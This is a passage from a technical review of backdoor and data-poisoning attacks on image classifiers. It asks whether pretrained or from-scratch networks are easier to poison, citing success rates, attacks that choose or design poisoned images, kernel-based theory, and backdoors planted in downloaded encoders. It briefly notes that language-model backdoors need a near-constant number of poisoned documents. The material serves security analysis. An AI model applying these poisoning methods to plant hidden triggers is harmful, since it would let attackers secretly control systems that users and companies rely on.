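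An attacker who lacks the pretrained weights can still benefit from knowing which images they were trained on. Aghakhani and colleagues put 5 poisoned images among 500, designing them with the help of 18 substitute networks. When they had trained the substitutes on the same images as the victim's frozen layers, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on average across eight victim networks. When the substitutes and the victim had no pretraining images in common, the rate was only 20% to 25%. The victims in that second test had also learned from half as many images, which may account for part of the drop.

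Fine-tuning the pretrained layers makes the attacker's knowledge of their weights less useful. Aghakhani and colleagues report that the standard version of Convex Polytope succeeded less than 5% of the time when the victim fine-tuned every layer. Attackers therefore began to match features at several layers at once. In the earlier version of the benchmark, full fine-tuning reduced the white-box success rate of Feature Collision from 16% to 4% and that of Convex Polytope from 24% to 17%.

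None of this is direct evidence about backdoors. A triggerless attack needs the model to misclassify only one image, which the attacker knows in advance, whereas a backdoor has to work on any new image that contains the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how narrow triggerless attacks are by flipping the target image horizontally after training. In the attacks' original settings, this cut Feature Collision's success rate from 92% to 7% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. An attack that fails when its target is mirrored would be of little use as a backdoor, which might have to send any battery with a white sticker to the paper bin.

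The TinyImageNet results also show that a pretrained victim is not always easier to poison. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against a victim trained from scratch and only 10.5% of black-box trials with pretrained layers, even though the poisoning rate from scratch was half as high. The 95% interval for the difference is about 13 to 54 percentage points. However, the victim trained from scratch used VGG16, the same architecture as the attacker's network, while the black-box victims used other architectures, so the comparison changes the attacker's knowledge as well as the training method.

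### Hidden triggers on known and unknown networks

A separate test by Schwarzschild and colleagues gives better evidence that knowing the weights can help a backdoor attacker. They reproduced the hidden-trigger attack in roughly its original setting, with 800 poisoned images in the full CIFAR-10 dataset and a larger patch of 8 × 8 pixels. The victim retrained only the last layer of the same modified AlexNet that the attacker had used, and the attack succeeded in 69% of trials.

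When the victim used a ResNet-18 but the attacker designed the images around the AlexNet, the success rate was 2%. Part of this drop occurred because ResNet-18 was harder to attack in any case. When the attacker apparently had the victim's own ResNet-18, the rate was 18%. Knowing the network therefore added 16 points. The 95% interval for this gain is about 4 to 28 points, even using the cautious standard error for the 2% figure.

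These victim networks had all been pretrained on CIFAR-10, the dataset that the attacker then poisoned. To remove this overlap, Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on CIFAR-100. The attacker still knew the pretrained weights.

| Attack | Original setting | Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 16% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 2% |
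| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 25% |

Three of the four attacks became much less effective, and the drop for the hidden-trigger backdoor is about seven times its standard error. One possible reason is that a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 already gives images of the same CIFAR-10 class very similar features. In the simple model of a frozen feature, a trigger stands out more when the clean features vary less. Features from CIFAR-100 would vary more within each new class, making the trigger harder to pick out. But this explanation does not predict the result for Convex Polytope, which became slightly more effective.

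For the recycling company, 25% is a better guide than 69%, because its photographs are not in the pretraining data. Even 25% may be too high, since the attacker in this test poisoned many more images than one contributor is likely to supply.

The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% in its original setting, training from scratch, to 2% in pretrained networks. Normalization and augmentation could explain the whole drop, because the pretrained networks were trained with both, and adding both to training from scratch had reduced the same attack's success rate to 1%.

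### Carlini's claim that pretrained models are easier to poison

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) states that models that start from pretrained weights are easier to poison. The experiments used semi-supervised learning, so the network guessed the labels of most of its training images. The attacker adds unlabeled images that change gradually from a correctly labeled image into the one the attacker wants the network to misclassify. As the network becomes confident about each image, it tends to give the next one the same label, until it gives that label to the chosen image.

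An attacker who knows the pretrained weights can shorten this path by searching for an image that is very close to the chosen one but that the network already puts in the desired class.

To test this, Carlini trained a network on half of the unlabeled data and gave its weights to the attacker. Training then continued on the other half, with poison equal to 0.1% of the unlabeled dataset. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. When training on CIFAR-10 started from random weights with the same poisoning rate, the attack succeeded in 7 of 8 trials against FixMatch, the most vulnerable of the three leading training methods.

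The success rate was therefore 80% with pretrained weights and 88% without them. The pretrained result is higher than the 67% average over all the methods and datasets that Carlini tested at this poisoning rate, but ten trials are too few to establish a difference in either direction. Success also depends heavily on the choice of images. In a larger test with 1,600 networks and shorter training, the success rate was 51% overall, ranging from 25% to 85% depending on the attacker's target class.

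Carlini also observed that the attack on the pretrained network worked very quickly. This is reasonable evidence that the network was easier to poison, but there is no measured comparison of speed. The attacker also had the pretrained weights every time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the attacker's knowledge. That would require a test in which the victim is pretrained but the attacker does not know the weights.

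The paper explicitly excludes backdoor attacks. The semi-supervised experiment in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* did use a backdoor, and the pretrained model was much less likely to learn it. Carlini's statement is therefore about attackers who know the weights and want one image misclassified, and is not a general finding about backdoors.

### A hidden trigger for networks trained from scratch

Attacks on networks trained from scratch had low success rates in the benchmark. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) provides strong evidence that this was because nobody had yet designed a good hidden-trigger attack for that setting, rather than because training from scratch is safer.

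The older hidden-trigger attack matches the features of a fixed network, which do not exist yet when a victim starts from random weights. In Sleeper Agent, the attacker instead makes small changes to target-class images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on triggered images with false labels would. While designing the images, the attacker retrains a substitute network on them several times, since the victim's network will also learn from poisoned data.

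Souri and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained the victim networks from scratch. They compared three attacks on the same pairs of classes.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 3.5% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.8% | 76.0% | 86.6% |

A network can learn a hidden backdoor even if the attacker has never seen its starting weights. In the main ResNet-18 experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its starting weights. The attack success rate was 25% with 50 poisoned images, 50% with 100 and 85% with 500.

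The conditions were easier for the attacker than in the original benchmark. Pixels could change by up to 16 instead of 8, the patch was 8 × 8 pixels instead of 5 × 5, and the backdoor had to work on images from only one class. Even with the limit on pixel changes reduced to 8, Sleeper Agent reached 37%, compared with 1% to 3% for the two older backdoor attacks in the benchmark.

The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't know the architecture, but it still often worked. Images designed around one ResNet-18 had an ASR of about 30% on MobileNetV2 and VGG11. An attacker can partly make up for not knowing the architecture by using several substitute networks. Designing the images around a mixture of MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34 networks raised the ASR to 46% on VGG11 and 70% on ResNet-18.

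The attacker did know the victim's training data, because the substitute networks learned from the same dataset. This is realistic if the victim uses a public dataset, but a contributor to the recycling company would not have the other contributors' photographs. Souri and colleagues did not test how well the attack works when the attacker lacks the training data. They also did not apply Sleeper Agent to pretrained victims, so their results do not show whether starting from random weights makes this attack easier or harder.

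Public weights were useful to attackers even when the victims did not use them. In their ImageNet experiments, Souri and colleagues began designing the poisoned images with pretrained networks from a PyTorch library, then trained the victim networks from scratch. Poisoning 0.05% of the dataset, about 500 images, gave an ASR of 44% on ResNet-18.

### Choosing which images to poison

A public model can also help an attacker who knows almost nothing about the victim. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied an attacker who supplies images of one class and has no access to the other classes, the victim's architecture or the training procedure. Only the choice of images is new, since the attack keeps the true labels and uses an ordinary visible trigger.

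The attacker uses a public pretrained model to find images whose features differ from those of the rest of their class. Such images are hard for a network to classify from their normal content, so the trigger becomes a more useful cue. In the recycling example, a crumpled, brightly colored wrapper would probably be a better choice than a plain white sheet of paper.

A patch trigger on 250 CIFAR-10 images, or 5% of the target class, had an ASR of 31% on ResNet-18 when the attacker chose the images at random and 86% when the attacker used a model trained on ImageNet without labels to guide the choice. The next table gives the results for the same kind of patch on 10% of the target class.

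| Victim network and dataset | Clean accuracy, random choice | ASR, random choice | ASR, choice guided by a public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 78.4% | 82.6% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues do not state the victims' starting weights. Their ResNet-18 had about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the one that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch, which suggests that it was trained from scratch too. Their vision transformer was 15 points more accurate than Yang and colleagues', so it almost certainly started from pretrained weights. If so, using a public model to choose images helps against both victims trained from scratch and fine-tuned ones, but the architectures differ, so it is impossible to tell which kind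 it helps against more.

The attacker does not need the same public model as the victim. With the patch on 10% of the class, choosing the images to patch with any of six models that had learned from images alone gave ASRs between 84% and 94% on ResNet-18, compared with 45% for choosing them at random. The benefit was smaller for traffic signs, which look less like the photographs in ImageNet. Images of waste on a conveyor belt are probably closer to ImageNet than traffic signs are, but nobody has tested the attack on them.

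In another experiment, the attacker had only 1,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class and added a faint wave pattern to 250 of them. Using the public model to choose the 250 raised the ASR from 45% to 69%. A contributor with a small collection of paper photographs could therefore use the same method, whether or not the company trains from scratch.

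## Why the starting weights change how a trigger is learned

In the closest comparisons so far, pretrained weights seemed to protect a network when the attacker had few poisoned images but made little difference when the attacker had hundreds. A good explanation should account for both results. The possible explanations concern how much influence one unusual image has, how well pretrained networks tolerate wrong labels, whether networks that learn better also learn triggers better, and how quickly training changes the weights.

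### The influence of one poisoned image

If training changes a network's weights only slightly, its output changes almost in proportion:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\phi(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ denotes the starting weights, and each entry of $\phi(x)$ measures how much the output for image $x$ changes when one weight changes. These entries depend only on the image and the starting weights, so training the whole network resembles training a head on millions of frozen features. The *neural tangent kernel*, $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, is large when a training step on one image strongly affects the output for the other. The approximation is exact only for certain infinitely wide networks, but in ordinary networks the features change during training.

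In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh use this approximation to calculate the effect of a single poisoned image. Suppose a model with two classes, labeled −1 and +1, has fitted its clean training data. The attacker adds an image $x_p$ with the label $y_p$. The prediction for a triggered test image $x_a$ then changes by

$$\Delta f(x_a)=\frac{\phi(x_p)^\top(I-P)\,\phi(x_a)}{\phi(x_p)^\top(I-P)\,\phi(x_p)}\;\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big)$$

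The matrix $P$ projects features onto the directions that the clean images span, so $I-P$ keeps only the unused part of an image, which no combination of clean images can reproduce. The last factor is the clean model's error on the poisoned image, which is about 2 for an image of a battery that the model scores at −1 and the attacker labels +1. The numerator measures how much the unused parts of the poisoned image and the test image overlap. The denominator is the squared size of the poisoned image's unused part. If this part is small, the model needs a large weight on it to fit the false label, and that weight also changes the score of every other image that shares it. In statistics, *leverage* is the ability of an unusual data point to pull a fitted model toward itself.

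This example applies a linear model to a toy dataset from the same paper. Each photograph has three features. The first ranges from −100 to 100 and is unrelated to the material. The second is +1 for paper and −1 for batteries. The third responds to the white square and is zero in all 402 clean photographs. The model learns the weights (0, 1, 0), so it correctly gives a battery with a square a score of −1.

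The attacker now adds one photograph of a battery with a square, with features (0, −1, 1), and labels it +1 for paper. The clean model's error on this photograph is 2. The unused part of the photograph is its third feature, which has the same value in the triggered test photographs, so the fraction equals 1 and their scores rise by 2. The new weights are (0, 1, 2). All 201 batteries score +1 when they carry the square, and the scores of clean photographs don't change.

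A fainter square in the training photograph would have a stronger effect. If the photograph's third feature were 0.5 instead of 1, the scores would rise by 4. With a third feature of 4, they would rise by only 0.5, and the batteries would still be classified as batteries. In real images, Hayase and Oh's optimization program also generally made the trigger fainter, especially when the attacker could add only a few images.

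In the feature-shift model and in the theory of Flynn and colleagues, this is the extreme case, in which clean photographs don't vary at all along the trigger's direction.

Even when the trigger lies in an unused direction, the backdoor works only if the model generalizes from the poisoned image to very different ones. Hayase and Oh tested their toy dataset with two nonlinear kernels. One poisoned point flipped the prediction for every triggered test point with the neural tangent kernel of a three-layer network, but for only one with a Laplace kernel, in which each example mainly influences its close neighbors.

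### More poisoned images and more clean ones

A real poisoned photograph also has peculiarities of its own, such as a particular dent in the battery. These may lie in unused directions too, and the network can use them to memorize the false label without learning the trigger. Let $t$ be the size of the unused part that all triggered photographs share, and $r$ the size of the part that belongs to one photograph alone. For $m$ poisoned photographs whose peculiarities don't overlap, the same mathematics gives

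$$\Delta f(x_a)=2\,\frac{mt^2}{mt^2+r^2}$$

The score changes from −1 to above zero only if $mt^2>r^2$, where $m$ is the number of photographs the attacker poisons, $t$ is the size of the trigger's effect, and $r$ is the size of the photographs' peculiarities. If the peculiarities are three times as large as the trigger's effect, the attacker needs at least ten photographs.

This formula does not depend on the number of clean photographs, as long as they have no component along the trigger's direction. This is consistent with the finding that backdooring a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents.

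Regularization brings the dataset's size back in. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied $m$ poisoned images with almost identical features, in a kernel model with $n$ training images and a penalty $\lambda$ on complicated solutions. The size of their effect on a triggered image is

$$\frac{k_0\,m}{n\lambda+k_\zeta\,m}$$

where $k_0$ measures the similarity between the triggered image and the poisoned ones, and $k_\zeta$ the similarity of the poisoned ones to each other. The effect grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off. With a fixed penalty, doubling the dataset doubles the number of poisoned images needed for the same effect.

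Small datasets leave more directions unused because $n$ images can span at most $n$ directions. A ResNet-18's features have 512 directions. The 240 or so photographs of ants and bees leave at least 272 of them unused, whereas the recycling company's 10,000 photographs could span all 512. Developers who fine-tune usually have small datasets, so they may be more exposed to a few poisoned images. But this exposure comes from the dataset's size, not the starting weights, because a network trained from scratch on the same 240 photographs would have at least as many unused directions.

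### Where the starting weights enter

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a theorem that separates the influence of the data from that of the starting weights. They consider logistic regression on data that do not use every direction, and assume that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then ends at

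$$\hat w=w^*_{\text{data}}+\operatorname{proj}_{\perp}w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the training data, and the second is the part of the starting weights that lies outside the span of that data. Training never changes this second part, so pretraining can affect the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs but not on inputs like those in the training set.

The same split holds for squared error, so it applies to the three-feature example. Suppose pretraining had left a weight of −5 on the feature that detects the square. No clean photograph activates this feature, so training only on clean photographs would leave the weight at −5, and a battery with a square would score −6. If the training data includes one poisoned photograph and training runs to completion, the weight becomes 2, whatever its starting value.

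Clean pretrained weights could therefore delay a backdoor without preventing it. This would be consistent with both the pretrained model's early advantage in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* and the nearly equal attack success rates (ASRs) in the Checkerboard comparison.

However, the theorem takes the features as given, and in a neural network the starting weights also determine the features. The starting weights can therefore change $t$ and $r$, and so change the number of poisoned images an attacker needs.

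### Designing poison with the kernel

Hayase and Oh also used the kernel to design poisoned images. They mainly attacked a wide ResNet with about ten million weights, trained from scratch to separate trucks from deer. The trigger was a faint pattern of vertical stripes. The attacker trained a network on clean data, calculated its kernel, used the kernel to choose promising images, and then adjusted their pixels. Ten images poisoned this way gave an ASR of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten randomly chosen trucks with the ordinary trigger.

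They then replaced or removed one part of the method at a time.

| Method, with ten poisoned images | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full method, with the kernel of a trained network | 72.1% |
| Kernel of a network with random weights | 11.3% |
| Kernel of an infinitely wide network | 23.1% |
| Random noise instead of well-chosen starting images | 12.0% |
| Well-chosen images with no pixel adjustment | 16.2% |

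The victim network was trained from scratch in both cases, so the difference between 72.1% and 11.3% is not evidence that trained weights make a network easier to backdoor. Only the attacker's model of the training process differed. The poisoned images designed with random weights worked well against the kernel they were designed for but failed against the real network, whose features had changed a great deal during training. Most of that change apparently happened early, because using the weights from after a single epoch already made the attack much more effective.

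### The same ConvNeXt with two sets of starting weights

In an appendix, Hayase and Oh trained the victim model, a small ConvNeXt, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The model learned to separate two ImageNet classes, slot machines and Australian terriers, and the striped trigger was meant to make it classify slot machines as terriers. In the table, "random choice" means that the attacker added the trigger to randomly chosen images of slot machines and labeled them as terriers.

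| Poisoned images | From scratch, random choice | Pretrained, random choice | Pretrained, designed with the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% | 60% |
| 10 | 94% | 74% | 96% |
| 30 | 96% | 92% | 100% |

By interpolation, reaching an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% takes between one and two randomly chosen images when the network is trained from scratch, and about seven when it starts from pretrained weights. A single image designed with the kernel was enough for an ASR of 100% in the network trained from scratch.

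This is one of the few comparisons that keep the architecture, trigger and number of poisoned images the same. The differences at one and three poisoned images are far too large to come from the choice of the 50 test images. They could still depend on which images the attacker poisoned, which matters most when there are so few. The pretrained network may also have had some layers frozen.

The network trained from scratch also misclassified 10% of triggered slot machines without any poison. Its clean accuracy was above 90%, against at least 99% for the pretrained network. If its boundary between the classes was less certain, the trigger could push an image across it more easily. Pretrained features may also capture more detail in each photograph, which would increase $r$ and make it easier to memorize one odd photograph without changing the others. Either difference could explain why the gap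 is large with three images and almost gone with thirty.

A difference of this size would hardly matter to the recycling company, because one contributor who can supply 50 photographs has more than enough to backdoor either network in this test. Ten classes and a larger dataset could change both thresholds, however.

### Wrong labels with and without a pattern

Pretrained networks can tolerate many wrong labels. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replaced labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random ones at eleven levels of corruption, from no labels to all of them. They trained one wide ResNet from scratch and fine-tuned all layers of another pretrained on a low-resolution version of ImageNet.

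Averaged over the eleven strengths, pretraining reduced the test error from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with training from scratch. The benefit did not depend on pretraining with the same kinds of objects. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, the error was 14.5%.

Part of the benefit probably came from the training recipe. The network starting from scratch trained for 100 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.1, while the pretrained one trained for 10 epochs at 0.001. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that networks start to memorize wrong labels if training goes on too long, and training can stop early for a pretrained network because it already has useful features.

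Random errors have nothing in common, so the network has to memorize each one separately. In the formula with $t$ and $r$, this means $t=0$, so the predictions for other images don't change. The false labels in a backdoor attack follow a consistent rule that the network can learn, so a network that resists random errors may still learn a trigger.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a pattern much more like a trigger. They added a color tint to ImageNet photographs so that the tint was related to the correct label during training but not during testing. A network that relied on the tint would lose accuracy in testing. They trained a vision transformer from scratch, fine-tuned two pretrained versions in three ways, and compared networks with the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

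Pretraining gave almost no extra protection against the misleading tint, even when the match between tint and label was made stronger or weaker. It helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had a random tint absent from training. This fits the paper's theorem, because pretraining influences the network's behavior where the training data provide no information, but the network learns to use the tint from those data.

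The tint test is only indirect evidence about backdoors, because it measures how much accuracy drops when a widespread cue becomes misleading, whereas a backdoor usually relies on a few falsely labeled images. The ConvNeXt results suggest that pretrained weights may matter more when the pattern appears in so few images.

Pretraining can also help indirectly, by making it practical to use a dataset small enough to check by hand. In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to recognize hair color in celebrity photographs. A model fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced examples was more robust than one fine-tuned on the full dataset, which contained a misleading correlation. The recycling company could check 64 photographs more easily than 10,000, but 64 would probably be too few to cover ten kinds of waste.

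### Whether better learners are easier to backdoor

A trigger is a predictive pattern like any other, so a network that learns ordinary patterns well might also learn triggers well. Among the six networks that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, those with higher accuracy also tended to have higher attack success rates (ASRs). The two transformers had low accuracy and low ASRs, which Yang and colleagues attribute to transformers needing more data than CIFAR-10 provides to learn either the ordinary task or the backdoor.

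Other results are mixed. Truong and colleagues also found that more accurate models were less robust to poisoning on the flower photographs, but on CIFAR-10 the most accurate models were also the most robust. Abad and colleagues found VGG-19 easier to backdoor than ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, although its clean accuracy was lower (93.0% against 96.9%). AlexNet was the least accurate and the hardest to backdoor, which fits the trend.

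The evidence against the accuracy hypothesis is even stronger when the extra accuracy comes from pretraining. In the Checkerboard experiment on ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned networks were at least 10 points more accurate than the ResNet-18 trained from scratch, but their ASR was not clearly higher. In the ConvNeXt test, the pretrained network was both more accurate and harder to backdoor.

A likely reason is that accuracy can rise in different ways. Among networks trained from scratch on the same data, higher accuracy means that a network is better at extracting patterns from that data, including the trigger. Pretraining improves accuracy by adding knowledge of natural objects from another dataset, but it teaches the network nothing about the trigger.

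For clean-label attacks, the kernel formula predicts that better networks are harder to backdoor, because the factor $y_p-f(x_p)$ is close to zero when the clean model already classifies a poisoned photograph correctly. The checkerboard attack still worked on the pretrained networks, but the formula describes only the end of training with squared error. A pretrained network may learn the checkerboard earlier, while its new head, which starts with random weights, still causes large errors on the target class.

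### The backdoor learning slope

Cinà and colleagues measure how readily a model learns a backdoor by gradually increasing the weight of the poisoned images in the loss:

$$w^*(\beta)\in\arg\min_w\;L(D,w)+\beta\,L(P,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ the poisoned images, and $\Omega$ a penalty on large weights. At $\beta=0$ the model ignores the poison, and at $\beta=1$ it treats poisoned and clean images alike. The *backdoor learning slope* describes how fast the loss on triggered test images, $L_{\text{trig}}$, starts to fall as $\beta$ rises from zero:

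$$\text{slope}=-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{trig}}}{\partial\beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

The arctangent keeps the slope between −1 and 1. When the slope is near 1, the model learns the backdoor even if the poisoned samples have little weight in training, and when it is near 0, the model hardly learns the backdoor. Strong regularization usually lowers the slope, because simple linear models have to increase their weights to learn the backdoor.

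Short fine-tuning at a low learning rate also keeps the weights close to their starting values, so it should lower the slope in much the same way. The measurements on fully trained neural networks support this only weakly. The derivative is unstable for such networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated it by training with two values of $\beta$ and dividing the difference in loss by the difference in $\beta$. The table shows the estimates from $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ for a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001.

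| Share of data poisoned | Epochs | Estimated slope | Triggered images on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.903 | 42% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.928 | 53% |
| 15% | 10 | 0.919 | 88% |
| 15% | 50 | 0.938 | 89% |

More epochs raised both the slope and the attack success rate (ASR), as expected. But the run with 5% poison and 50 epochs had a higher slope than the run with 15% poison and 10 epochs, even though its attack succeeded far less often. With a much smaller step in $\beta$, all four slopes were above 0.995. For neural networks, the slope is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the ASR directly. These networks also all started from pretrained weights, so their slopes can't be used to compare pretrained and random starting weights.

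Granziol's experiments suggest that longer training also helps the attacker when a network starts from random weights. With a penalty that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the image, training a 110-layer ResNet for 450 epochs instead of 90 improved its training accuracy but made the poison more effective.

### A race between the trigger and the class features

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) worked out how quickly a simple two-layer network learns a trigger when starting from random weights. Only the first layer is trainable. Each image consists of patches, and one patch contains one of $K$ features that reveal the class. The attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger and gives the image a false label.

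Let $\|u\|$ be the strength of a class feature, $\|v\|$ the strength of the trigger, and $\sigma_0$ the scale of the random starting weights. With $m$ poisoned images out of $n$, the number of training steps is roughly proportional to

$$T_{\text{class}}\approx\frac{K}{\sigma_0\|u\|^3},\qquad T_{\text{trigger}}\approx\frac{n}{m\,\sigma_0\|v\|^3}$$

Li and Liu describe this as a race. Each of the $K$ class features appears in about $n/K$ images and the trigger in $m$, so the trigger needs either more images or greater strength to be learned first. In the recycling example, $n/m$ is 200. With 25 class features, the network would learn the square first if the square were more than twice as strong as a class feature, because $2^3\times25=200$. With 200 class features, equal strength would be enough.

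A backdoor attack can work even if the network doesn't learn the trigger faster than it learns the clean images, as long as training continues until it has learned the trigger. In Li and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a BadNets patch and poisoned 5% of the data, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones during the first five epochs. But when Yang and colleagues used a faint checkerboard trigger and kept the true labels, the loss on poisoned images was similar to the loss on clean ones, or higher. A defense that looks for images the network learns unusually fast therefore missed the poisoned images, and the attack success rate was still 97.6% after the defense.

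The formula also gives a reason to count poisoned images instead of using percentages. The number of steps needed is proportional to $n/m$, and with a fixed batch size, the number of steps per epoch is proportional to $n$. The number of epochs needed is therefore proportional to $1/m$, whatever the size of the dataset. Li and Liu's tests on MNIST, an ordinary image-classification task, agree fairly well with this.

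| Training images | Lowest tested poisoning rate with an ASR above 95% | Number of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| 6,000 | 3% | 180 |
| 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

The poisoning rates rose in steps of one percentage point, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower. The pattern also did not hold for the smallest dataset, where 200 poisoned images out of 2,000 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of only 69%. The predicted speeds were less accurate. With 10,000 images, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% halved the time until the ASR stayed above 95%, whereas the formula implies that the time should fall to a fifth.

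Li and Liu analyzed only random starting weights, but their equations suggest how pretraining might affect the learning of a trigger. In their model, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to how strongly the network responds to it at the start. Pretrained filters already respond to many class features, so the network learns the ordinary task quickly. If they also respond to the trigger three times as strongly as random filters do, the network needs a third as many steps to learn it. If they respond more weakly, it needs more steps. Compared with a randomly initialized network, a pretrained one could therefore learn a sharp-edged white square faster but a faint, unusual pattern more slowly.

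The learning time in the model is also inversely proportional to the learning rate. With the same initial response, learning would take a hundred times as many steps at a rate of 0.001 as at 0.1. The pretrained network of Hendrycks and colleagues was also trained for only a tenth as many epochs, so its training settings could have delayed a backdoor far more than its starting weights did. Learning rates can be compared this way only between similar optimizers. AdamW, which Yang and colleagues used for fine-tuning, rescales each step, so their rate of 0.0001 does not imply that the weights moved a thousand times more slowly than with SGD at 0.1.

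### Features that adapt to the trigger

A network can also build a new feature for the trigger during training. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a model that can do this with one that cannot. The model that cannot is trained in the "lazy" way, meaning its features stay fixed and only a linear combination of them changes. The other model adds a single neuron that squares its input and whose weights point in the best direction for detecting the trigger.

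They derived the trigger strength $\alpha$ that an attacker needs when the poisoned share $\pi$ is small:

$$\alpha_{\text{lazy}}\propto\pi^{-1/2},\qquad \alpha_{\text{feature learning}}\propto\pi^{-1/4}$$

An attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned images needs a trigger ten times as strong against the lazy model, but only about three times as strong against the one that learns features. The highest possible ASR is the same for both. In experiments with synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a network that learned features needed a weaker trigger than one in the lazy regime at every poisoning rate.

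Frozen-feature training is lazy by definition because the features don't change, while training from scratch at a high learning rate usually changes them a lot. Full fine-tuning can fall anywhere in between, depending on how far the weights move. A cautiously fine-tuned network would therefore be harder to backdoor than one trained from scratch, but long or aggressive fine-tuning would remove that advantage.

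However, Seddik and Seddik assume that a lazy model's features have little or no connection to the trigger. They show that a random feature direction barely responds to a given trigger when the data have many dimensions. Pretrained features are not random, and some may respond strongly to a square or a sticker. Frozen pretrained layers could therefore be much easier to backdoor than the lazy formula suggests, as the high ASRs on VGG-19 with frozen filters indicate.

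A network's ability to adapt also differs from its size. Larger networks may be easier to backdoor, as Carlini and Terzis found for image-caption models, but a ResNet-18 has the same number of weights whether they start random or pretrained. Size can explain a difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning only if the two use the weights differently, for example because a low learning rate or a short run keeps most of them near their starting values.

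## Pretrained models that are already poisoned

In the comparisons so far, the pretrained weights were clean and only the task data was poisoned. But downloaded weights can also contain a backdoor, a danger that training from scratch avoids. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober Irizar, 2023) examines whether a network's architecture could carry one too. An architectural backdoor would matter much more to a company that copied a stranger's unusual design than to one that trained a standard ResNet.

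### A second place to put the poison

For a network trained from scratch, the poisoning budget is the number of poisoned images in the task data. For a pretrained network, *Secure Transfer Learning* lists three possibilities: an attacker can poison the encoder (the pretrained layers), the task data, or both with the same trigger.

The encoder's publisher may plant a backdoor in it, or someone else may download a clean model, add a backdoor and upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face. An outsider may also slip poisoned images into the pretraining data. Only the size of this last attack can be measured by counting poisoned images. In all three cases, the recycling company's own 10,000 photographs could be clean, so checking them would not reveal the backdoor.

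Even a tiny share of a pretraining dataset can contain many images. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) studied an attacker who wants to be able to target any class after training. They trained networks from scratch on large subsets of ImageNet, each with 12,000 poisoned images.

| Classes | Training images | Poisoned share | Poisoned images per class | ASR, average over all target classes |
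|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.0 million | 0.40% | 6 | 99.7% |
| 4,000 | 5.5 million | 0.22% | 3 | 91.8% |
| 6,000 | 7.8 million | 0.15% | 2 | 47.3% |

On the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, 2,000 poisoned images gave an ASR of 80%. That is two images per class, but 40 times as many as the contributor in the recycling example supplied. These rates apply to the original classes. A company that fits a new head replaces those classes, so its ASR could be very different.

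Poisoning both the encoder and the task data can be more effective than poisoning the encoder alone. In one test in *Secure Transfer Learning*, an attack called CorruptEncoder poisoned the pretraining data, and the victim then trained a head for ten ImageNet classes. The ASR was 58% with clean task data and over 92% when the task data contained the same trigger. However, the poisoned task data may account for most of the higher figure, because a BadNets patch in the task data had an ASR of 93% on the same ten classes with a clean encoder. Separating the two effects would require testing a clean encoder with task data that contains CorruptEncoder's trigger.

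### Why clean training data may not remove a backdoor

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a linear model. Suppose fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights $w$ and adjusts them after each clean image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, which is 0 or 1:

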